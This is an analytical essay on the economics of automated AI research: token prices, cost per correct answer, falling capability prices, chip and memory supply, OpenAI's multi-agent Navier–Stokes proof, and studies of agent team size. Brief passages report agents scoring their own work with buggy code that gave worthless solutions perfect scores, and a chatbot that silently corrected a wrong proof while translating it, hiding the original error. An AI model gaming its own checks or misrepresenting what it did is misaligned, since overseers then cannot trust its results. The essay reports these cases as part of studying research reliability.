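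Longer thinking would make stealing a model's weights less rewarding for anyone who wanted to run it at scale. In the earlier example, the model cost $300 million to train. At one cent per answer, a thief who wanted 30 billion answers would avoid half the total cost. At a dollar per answer, the thief would avoid only 1 per cent. But a thief who wanted only 1,000 answers at that price would pay $1,000 and avoid the whole $300 million. Ord therefore makes an exception for someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, who needs good answers to only a few questions. Longer thinking could bring more models up to the level such a person needs.

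Rules that depend on training computation would also be less reliable. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, a trade that large is realistic only for tasks where answers are easy to check, so the loophole is narrower than Ord's example implies. Ord also notes that the gains from current inference techniques often plateau. He would keep the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training, but he wants regulators to test models with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

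A company could also use the extra inference internally to produce training data for its next model. That computation counts towards the EU threshold, but the duties apply only when the company places the model on the European market. Ord warns that until then, the company's best model could improve a great deal without anyone outside the company knowing.

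## When does a copy cost less than a person?

On short software tasks that models can do, a copy already costs much less than a programmer. On open-ended research, the limited evidence suggests that people are better value once the budget passes a few thousand dollars. Employers need to know the price of a finished, correct piece of work to make this comparison, but developers list prices per token.

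### Three prices

The price per token is what a developer charges for the text a model reads and writes, usually quoted per million tokens. The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds. The price of a fixed ability is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given standard, such as a score of 75 per cent on a science exam. This price can fall sharply while the price per token stays the same, because new models can do more at the same price.

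A model with a lower price per token can cost much more per task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics and programming. In 21.8 per cent of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, up to 28 times as much. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 78 per cent lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but cost 22 per cent more across all the tasks. At those prices, Gemini 3 Flash must have used about five and a half times as many tokens.

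### The cost of one correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) combines price and reliability in one measure. A model's cost-of-pass is the expected cost of one correct solution, calculated as the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, so a correct solution costs four times as much as an attempt.

Suppose a programmer earning $75 an hour can fix a certain kind of bug in an hour, and two models can attempt the same fix. In the last column, the programmer also spends ten minutes checking each attempt by a model, which costs $12.50.

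| Who does the work | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per correct fix | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $0.50 | 5% | $10 | $260 |
| Dearer model | $3 | 60% | $5 | about $26 |
| Programmer | $75 | 100% | $75 | $75 |

The cheaper model costs more per correct fix than the more expensive one, even though each attempt costs a sixth as much. Once someone has to check its work, it also costs more than having the programmer do the fix. Lower token prices would hardly help, since almost all of the $260 is the programmer's time. Even if the more expensive model were free, each correct fix would still cost about $21 in checking. Copies are therefore cheapest where a computer can do the checking, for example by running a good set of tests.

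Dividing by the success rate is accurate only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and often it isn't. In the Erdős tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. An employer could instead let the model try each bug once and give the programmer the ones it fails to fix. With the more expensive model, this costs an average of $45.50 per bug: $3 for the attempt, $12.50 for the check and $30 for the programmer, who gets 40 per cent of the bugs. One attempt saves money whenever the attempt and the check together cost less than the success rate multiplied by the programmer's pay per bug. This is true exactly when the cost-of-pass, including checking, is below that pay, so the measure is useful even when retrying is pointless.

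Checks also miss mistakes. If 2 per cent of the fixes that pass contain a fault that costs $1,000 to correct, the average fix costs another $20. People make such mistakes too, so only the difference between the two error rates affects the cost comparison.

Spending more on each attempt can raise the success rate, but the gain has to be large enough to offset the extra cost. *Cost-of-Pass* tested majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the software takes the most common answer, and self-refinement, in which the model revises its own work. The improvements were small and rarely justified the expense.

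### An agent's hourly rate

Epoch AI compared GPT-5's cost with a programmer's pay on METR's hour-long software tasks. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens per task, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. The programmer might earn $50 to $100. Even if each GPT-5 attempt cost $10 and the programmer earned only $50, GPT-5 could fail four times out of five and still match the programmer's cost, provided that checking its work were free.

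That estimate dates from 2025 and prices every token as output, but agents read more than they write, and newer models have different prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides enough data to work out an hourly rate. According to reports it cites, some Apple engineers are allowed to use up to $300 of tokens a day. With Claude Opus 4.7, that would pay for about 5 million output tokens, plus the 25 input tokens that Epoch AI assumes for each output token. This comes to $60 per million output tokens, including the input. Opus 4.7 writes 40 to 45 tokens a second, or about 150,000 an hour, so an agent that writes without pause costs roughly $9 an hour. The same calculation gives about $1.50 an hour for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An Apple engineer's full allowance would pay for about four Opus agents, or 25 Kimi agents, for an eight-hour day.

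Li and Bye's figures imply a higher rate. If a fifth of their 33 to 171 million agents would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, each agent-hour costs about $18 to $45, assuming the lower revenue goes with the lower number of agents and the higher revenue with the higher number. Longer contexts may explain the gap, since an agent that rereads 100,000 tokens at each step costs far more to run than one that rereads 25,000.

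An agent-hour also differs from an hour's worth of human work. If Opus 4.7 needs as many output tokens as GPT-5 did, it takes between 40 minutes and six and a half hours to do what a programmer does in one hour, and costs $6 to $60. The top of that cost range overlaps with the programmer's hourly pay. AI labour may therefore not be nearly free for tasks that use more tokens, particularly after adding the cost of checking the work.

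### When the task is research

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to find the budget above which a person becomes better value than an agent for research. At this budget, called the "expenditure horizon", both achieve the same improvement for the same money. METR counts the cost of running the model, the computation for experiments and the human labour, in dollars.

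The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods put the effort at about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

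Six models then started from the record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. At METR's rate, it would cost about $3,750 for people to achieve a 1.5 per cent improvement. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

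METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and one contest can't represent research in general. There had already been 77 records, so the easy improvements were probably gone, making further progress harder for both people and agents. But the result fits a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents do cheap, simple work faster than people and fall behind as budgets grow. A laboratory with such agents would do best to give them many small jobs and leave the expensive, open-ended ones to its staff. Newer models may already have higher horizons.

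### How fast prices are falling

*The plunging price of thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman for Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that this cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model scored 75 per cent at about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price. This fall is far from typical, since at the average rate the price would have fallen only about 47-fold over 18 months.

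Much of the difference in how fast costs fall comes from timing. The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model has just reached it for the first time, and by 32 per cent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers, until competitors and better engineering bring the price down. Costs also fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

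*The Price of Progress* used data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis and found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cautions that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so the best scores have become more expensive even as any particular score has become cheaper.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline, using a price index built the way statistical agencies build theirs for computers. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from public benchmarks, and uses a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of the month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent, or 1.7-fold, a year (95 per cent interval 10 to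 59 per cent). The average list price rose by about 7 per cent a year, so all of the decline came from improvement in the models on sale.

| Source | What stays fixed | Price measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark score | Lowest cost per question | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | Cost of running the benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, cheapest models | Minimum capability | Lowest list price per token | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
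| Zhu, main index | Capability | Typical list price per token | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, existing models | The model itself | List price per token | 1.07-fold |

A company that never changes its model sees almost no saving (bottom row), because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price.

The larger disagreement is between the 13-fold figure and Zhu's. Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest option, while Zhu's index covers everything on sale, including models that are poor value. But even Zhu's cheapest models fell in price by only about 2-fold a year. The rest of the gap probably comes from tokens per task, which Emberson and Roodman include and a price per token leaves out. Differences in token use can be large. In the earlier FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 needed about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same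 score. The two studies also cover different periods and levels of ability.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data were too weak. One series showed a fall of 38 per cent a year, with an interval from a 77 per cent fall to an 86 per cent rise. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, so the index does not include any earlier change in how many tokens a model used. Zhu reported a per-task result in the paper's first version in August 2026 but has since withdrawn it. The data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, too few to confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

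The measured fall also depends on which months are included. Two months in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and small versions of GPT-5 entered the data, account for half of the fall in Zhu's main index. Starting the index one month later reduces the annual fall from 40 to 35 per cent. Including August 2026 raises it to 52 per cent, but only because the source of the prices changed that month. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

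All of these measures rely on benchmarks, which developers can train their models to do well on. If a cheap model matches an older one on a test but does worse on real work, the test scores overstate how far the price of useful ability has fallen. Zhu found signs of such contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, but reduced the estimated decline to between 29 and 32 per cent a year, depending on how the calculation handles errors in the capability scores. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also notes that cheaper capability does not guarantee lower prices for users. Companies may price strategically or sell at a loss, so the figures are not a precise measure of how fast the underlying cost is falling.

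### Demand and supply

When tasks get cheaper, people tend to buy more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year and doubled in the latest month. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated more cautiously that demand was growing about tenfold a year, based on Google's token counts and an estimate for all providers. It estimated that capacity, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold a year.

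To estimate capacity, Epoch AI modelled the world's Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that made up about 40 per cent of AI computing power in late 2025. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Output falls mainly because longer contexts take more work to process.

The demand estimate starts from the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47 per cent of whom use AI daily. If those daily users consumed tokens at the rate of Meta's staff, or up to the limit Apple allows some of its engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The top figure is already eight times what the chips could supply with the longest prompts. With 25,000-token prompts, it would exceed supply in about five months if both growth rates held. With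 short prompts, demand at the bottom figure would take more than four years to catch up with supply. The shortage is therefore much more likely to affect agents than people asking ordinary questions.

Token counts probably exaggerate the growth in demand for chips. Tom's Hardware reports that 96 per cent of the input to one call-centre consultancy's own agents in September was old conversation being reread, which takes much less computation than processing new text. Supply for long contexts has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold for the growth in agent capacity over the year to mid-2026, which is still only about half of tenfold.

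Rereading takes up memory, and memory is getting more expensive. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) reports that prices for mainstream server memory modules roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Micron, a memory manufacturer, expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028 and customers to pay more than they do now. More factories may end the spike, but the cost per bit stopped falling more than a decade ago. High-bandwidth memory makes up over 60 per cent of the component cost of an AI chip, so if its price doubled, components would cost about 60 per cent more.

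Buyers have not yet seen a general rise in token prices. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. This drop is weaker evidence against a shortage than it seems, because the average can fall even if no model's price changes. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 per cent in about a month, and moving to cheaper models lowers the average. It would also fall if models reread more saved text, because developers charge less for that. However, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Companies with far too few chips would have little reason to do this.

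### Cheaper abilities and dearer models

The price of a fixed ability can fall during a chip shortage because it depends on both the rent of a chip and the chip time a task needs. Suppose demand triples the rent, while smaller models and better software cut the chip time for last year's tasks to a tenth. Those tasks now cost 30 per cent of what they did. Work that only the newest, large model can do still needs as much chip time as before, so it costs three times as much. Epoch AI expects this kind of split, with everyday users moving to smaller models and companies paying high prices to use the largest ones for their most valuable work.

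A new model can cost more to use than its predecessor even when token prices don't rise. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $3.69 per task for Claude Fable 5.1, against $3.14 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had cut the price of saving text to the cache by 75 per cent, but the new model's reasoning and answers cost more. Tom's Hardware estimates that mid-range models offer about 90 per cent of the leading models' capability for a sixth of the cost. This makes them good value for routine work, but unsuitable for a laboratory whose research needs the leading models' full capability.

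The first model able to do a researcher's job would, by definition, be a new frontier model. Suppose it costs ten times as much as a researcher. If its price falls as fast as Roodman and Bye find for new abilities, it will match the researcher's pay in a little over six months. At their average rate, this would take 11 months, and at the rate of Zhu's main index, about four and a half years. The last figure is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that the number of tokens needed per task won't fall. But the faster rates come from short exam questions and games, and nobody has yet measured a comparable decline for long research projects.

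A laboratory can afford to use such a model before its customers can, because it doesn't pay the list price for its own copies. Epoch AI guesses that about half the price of OpenAI's models is gross margin. If so, a copy that would cost a customer $200 an hour costs OpenAI about $100. This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because an in-house copy then uses chips that could have served a paying customer, and the laboratory gives up the full $200 an hour.

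## What do many copies achieve on one research problem?

Many copies can reach a result much sooner than one copy can. It is less clear that they reach a better result, because in experiments much of the improvement comes from the extra computation they use. In the most striking case so far, roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 found a proof in under four days. OpenAI has not published results for a smaller group on the same problem, so the best evidence on what each extra agent adds comes from experiments with fewer than ten agents.

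### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blowup can happen. The agents that found the proof ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

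Each agent could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and exchange messages with others in its group. The successful group ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

If 10,000 agents shared those tokens equally over the 88 hours, each wrote 13 million, or about 41 a second. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) priced OpenAI's tokens at GPT-6 Astra's public rate, which works out at $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, each agent cost $650, or roughly $7 an hour, and the whole effort cost $6.5 million. This is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, which reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

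The real figure could be quite different, because OpenAI has not published what the unreleased model costs to run, and the calculation leaves out everything the agents read. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that a customer would have paid about $22 million at retail prices, or $25 per agent-hour.

The averages are also rough because OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through, after other agents had spent about 50 hours solving an easier problem. If the agents on the easier problem started at the same time as the rest, the main effort lasted only about 38 hours, and the 10,000 agents each averaged up to 95 tokens a second and cost up to $17 an hour. It is also unclear whether the 130 billion tokens include those written by groups that failed. Whatever the exact figures, the agents worked mostly alone, since they wrote about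 48,000 tokens for every message they sent.

### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose the problems and wrote the prompts. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents showed that such a fluid can blow up even without an outside force.

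The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had this help. During the run, OpenAI also replaced the model with a version trained for longer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the resulting paper acknowledges both mathematicians and AI models. On the range set out at the start, these automated researchers worked under fairly close direction.

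The agents also relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The strategy combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, called layers, into a single flow that blows up. It needed an outside force to push the fluid, and combining the layers made that force too irregular for the prize problem. The remaining step was to find a version with a smooth force.

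The Clay Institute accepts any of four results on the Navier–Stokes problem, labelled A to D. A and B would show that flows always stay smooth, while C and D would show that they can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which left the case with no outside force open. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming that flows can break down in that case too. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody can check the paper fully until the two mathematicians release a file of numerical data.

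Buckmaster and Alpöge are also in a dispute with OpenAI over credit. They had worked on related problems for almost a year using Claude and Codex, and by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that it later traced to them. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to prove the Euler result with an outside force.

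The dispute affects how much of the result to credit to the number of agents. Even on OpenAI's account, the company spent millions of dollars on this kind of problem because of a rumour that somebody had solved one. A laboratory choosing among hundreds of open questions without such a hint would waste more of its agents' work. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens in total on all the problems, and the announcement reports solutions only to Navier–Stokes and Euler.

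### How far the proof has been checked

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. A successful check proves only the theorem as written in the code, so people still have to confirm that it is the theorem they meant.

The check does not show that the written paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the paper and the Lean proof differ. For example, the paper controls *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5 and uses a different argument. In a simpler test, they gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. It returned a correct proof, which hid the mistake in the original.

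Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. As of late November 2026, there is good reason to believe the theorem, but mathematicians have not finished reviewing the written proof.

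We can't tell from this how many agents the problem needed. At 41 tokens a second, one agent would take about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens, so OpenAI had to run many agents to write that many in a week. But 1,000 agents might also have found the proof in a week, or 100 agents in a month.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested different numbers of agents on 30 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. A controlling program kept a shared collection of solutions and their scores. Whenever an agent was free, the program gave it a good solution to improve, or two to combine. Each agent had its own chip for experiments, so adding an agent also added computing power. The table gives the average percentage of human entrants that the system beat.

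| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without shared solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did much better than one, but eight did only slightly better than four. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the experiment cannot show whether eight agents do better than four.

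Eight agents working for 3 hours scored slightly higher than one agent working for 24 hours, 59.9 against 56.8, with the same chip time. Dividing the work among eight agents therefore saved 21 hours without lowering the score, so the flattening does not mean that the agents got in each other's way. Extra agents added less and less because, as with extra hours, each further point requires beating stronger competitors.

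Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarised the results in a formula. If *N* is the number of agents and *t* the number of hours, the predicted score is 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), where

*g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1)

and the logarithms are to base 10. The formula accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in scores. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose a curve that had to flatten and approach 100, and they fitted it to only four team sizes (1, 2, 4 and 8).

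The formula allows a rough comparison between adding agents and using a better model. Eight agents scored 71.8 after 24 hours with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 81.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula implies that the older model would need about 66 agents to reach 81.5. That number is well outside the tested range, but it suggests that the modest model upgrade was worth roughly an eightfold increase in copies.

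When researchers add chips along with agents, it is hard to tell whether better results come from teamwork or from the extra computation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company. An agent in the role of chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same parameters, and they share files and a message board. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that kept working until it had written as many tokens as the whole team. They also ran eight agents separately and had the same model choose the best of their answers.

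All three methods scored about the same on average across 12 benchmarks. Where the team beat an ordinary single agent, giving the single agent more tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed. It finished in about a third of the time the single agent needed for the same number of tokens. On hard proof problems, for example, it took 48 minutes instead of 132. It also took a little over half as long as running eight separate agents, because that method had to wait for the slowest attempt and then for the model to read all eight.

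Nine agents were only three times as fast as one because some steps had to wait for others. Between 26 and 50 per cent of the team's tokens were used in the longest chain of dependent steps, so adding more specialists to do the other steps would not have shortened the work further. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs, assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens a second. On a busy system, the team's speed advantage could shrink if its agents had to wait for chips.

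Over longer periods, the advantage nearly disappeared. On open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, one agent finished with an average of 18.5 per cent. Teams of two or four specialists scored 19 to 20 per cent, and a team of eight scored about 18 per cent.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four separate agents on the same total budget, using four tasks where a computer scores each attempt. The four agents did better on three of the tasks. On a programming contest, for instance, their average best score was 21 per cent higher. They did no better than the single agent at improving the training of a small language model.

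Some of this gain comes from keeping the best of four agents' results, because single-agent scores in the programming contest varied a great deal between runs. But the four agents also levelled off, improving by only 1.2 per cent over the second half of the budget.

Agents become more cautious as their contexts fill with past attempts. Tan and colleagues also tested teams of four agents that could see one another's solutions. Early in a run, these agents changed about 150 lines of code at a time and wrote about 28,000 tokens of reasoning. Later they changed about 30 lines and wrote 7,000 tokens. To counter this, the researchers deleted everything except the best solution and restarted all the agents from it. From the same stalled point in the programming contest, teams that continued gained 1.4 per cent, while teams that restarted gained 9.2 per cent at lower cost. Restarting also helped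 single agents, but less. With three restarts, the team beat the four separate agents by an average of 10 per cent across the four tasks.

### Work that divides and work that does not

How much a team helps depends on how easily the work divides. Translating a large program into another programming language is easy to divide, because each agent can take a different file, existing tests can check the result, and few agents need to know what the others are doing. A proof is harder to divide, because nobody knows which intermediate results it will need until somebody has found the main idea.

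The results from Zarov and colleagues show how much this varies between tasks. Scores are percentages, and a team's size is the largest number of specialists it could hire.

| Task | One agent | Team of 2 | Team of 4 | Team of 8 | One agent, as many tokens as the team of 8 | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
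| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Difficult searches (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Changes to existing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

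Professional work and research reports improved with every increase in team size, probably because the work can be divided among specialists and then combined. Separate attempts were best for difficult searches, where only one agent has to find the answer and the model can recognise it. Proofs improved with a small team but got worse as the team grew. In both kinds of software work, the largest team did worse than a single agent. One likely reason is that a change to one part of a program can break another, so the agents have to keep track of each other's changes.

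Communication becomes a problem as teams grow. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight agents and almost 50 million for 10,000. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, so most pairs cannot have exchanged one directly.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured this cost by having between 1 and 32 agents build the same web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they call the most efficient size, but total token use kept rising as they added agents. A customer who wants one finished application pays for the total, so the smallest team was the cheapest. This part of the study did not measure the applications' quality or how quickly the agents finished, so a larger team might still be worth the money to someone in a hurry.

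Hierarchy reduces the number of conversations. In the company experiment, training increased the share of lead engineers among the chief executive's hires from 1 to 11 per cent on software-building tasks. The lead engineer built the core of the program for the others to extend. Lead engineers spent 6.5 per cent of their actions on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for the other specialists, who mostly kept up by reading the lead's work.

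Models seem to need training to work well in a team. The trained model did better in a team of eight than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Two other models without this training did worse in the team on 12 of 16, though they may have struggled with unfamiliar tools. Giving copies of an ordinary model a shared message board might therefore not be enough to make them an effective research team.

### Duplicated ideas and shared errors

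Copies of a model with the same prompt tend to produce the same ideas. They share parameters, so given the same text they assign the same probabilities to the next token, and their outputs differ only because tokens are chosen at random. If 7,000 out of 10,000 copies begin with the same approach to a problem, most of their early work will be duplication.

Large numbers still help if the right idea is rare. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying the approach that works, at least one of 10,000 copies will almost certainly try it. This may be the best argument for a group as large as OpenAI's. As with other repeated attempts, the benefit depends on recognising the successful one, and there is no benefit if the model would never think of the approach.

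Shared errors are most harmful when copies judge each other's work. If a reviewer misses a certain kind of mistake 20 per cent of the time, three independent reviewers will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Three copies with exactly the same blind spot will still miss it 20 per cent of the time. More generally, if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* copies' estimates is only as accurate as the average of

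*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, eight copies are worth about five independent judges, and 10,000 copies are worth about ten.

Letting the copies talk can make this better or worse. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debating agents adopted a wrong majority view, and others in which groups compromised on an answer worse than their best member's. Agents' proposals become more alike as soon as they read one another's solutions, but without communication, good ideas don't spread. In the Kaggle experiment, eight agents that could not build on each other's solutions levelled off at about the score that one agent eventually reached.

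Giving the copies different roles seems to help. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to speed up small programs for AI chips, running on either GPT-6 Astra or the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Sharing experience made the final program faster in five of seven comparable cases. In the other two, both with Luna, it made the program 13 and 31 per cent slower. When the agents also had specialised roles, they produced the fastest program in all seven cases, 1 to 34 per cent faster than with sharing alone.

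In this system, a lead agent decides what to pass on, and each finding comes with the conditions under which it held. The lead may bring at most one additional agent into an unsolved problem, so that the whole team does not pursue the same doubtful explanation. The experiment does not separate the effects of these rules. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat their runs or give each arrangement equal computation, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

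OpenAI also gave its groups different versions of the problem and let them work separately before combining their ideas. This reduces duplication, but it did not remove blind spots that all the copies share, because every agent had the same parameters.

An outside check can catch errors that every copy makes. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by letting agents measure their own solutions instead of scoring them on hidden data. Sometimes a bug in an agent's measuring code gave a worthless solution a perfect score, and the system kept building on it. After 24 hours, eight agents that scored themselves reached 56.8, the same as one agent with reliable scoring, and they did not improve over the next two days.

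## How quickly can a laboratory put automated researchers to work?

A laboratory that has just trained a model could probably have thousands of copies doing research within a day or so. Safety testing takes weeks, but staff can start using the model before it finishes. It takes months to learn which research the copies do well and to find ways to check their work.

### From the end of training to the first task

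Chan and colleagues argue that a laboratory can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. The laboratory first must copy the file of parameters to every server that will run the model. A 100-gigabit network link carries DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 800 gigabytes in just over a minute. Each server that has the file can pass it on to another, so the number of servers with the file doubles every round. Ten rounds would reach 1,000 servers in about 11 minutes. Loading the parameters from a server's ordinary memory onto its chips then takes seconds. Real deployments take longer, because engineers must test the serving software with the new model and clear other work off the chips, but they can do much of this before training ends.

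A laboratory doesn't need to hire automated researchers. A new employee may take months to learn the laboratory's code and working habits, while a copy of a model receives them as text at the start of its context. Eight Nvidia H200 chips running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a quarter of their peak speed could read 100,000 tokens of this text in about five seconds.

A copy retains nothing once its context is gone, so agents on long projects need written notes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each agent began every new attempt in a fresh session and kept a file of what it had tried and how well that had worked.

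An agent also needs accounts, a computer to run code on, chips for experiments and limits on what it may do. People have to set these up the first time, but a later model can often use the same setup, as one did partway through OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

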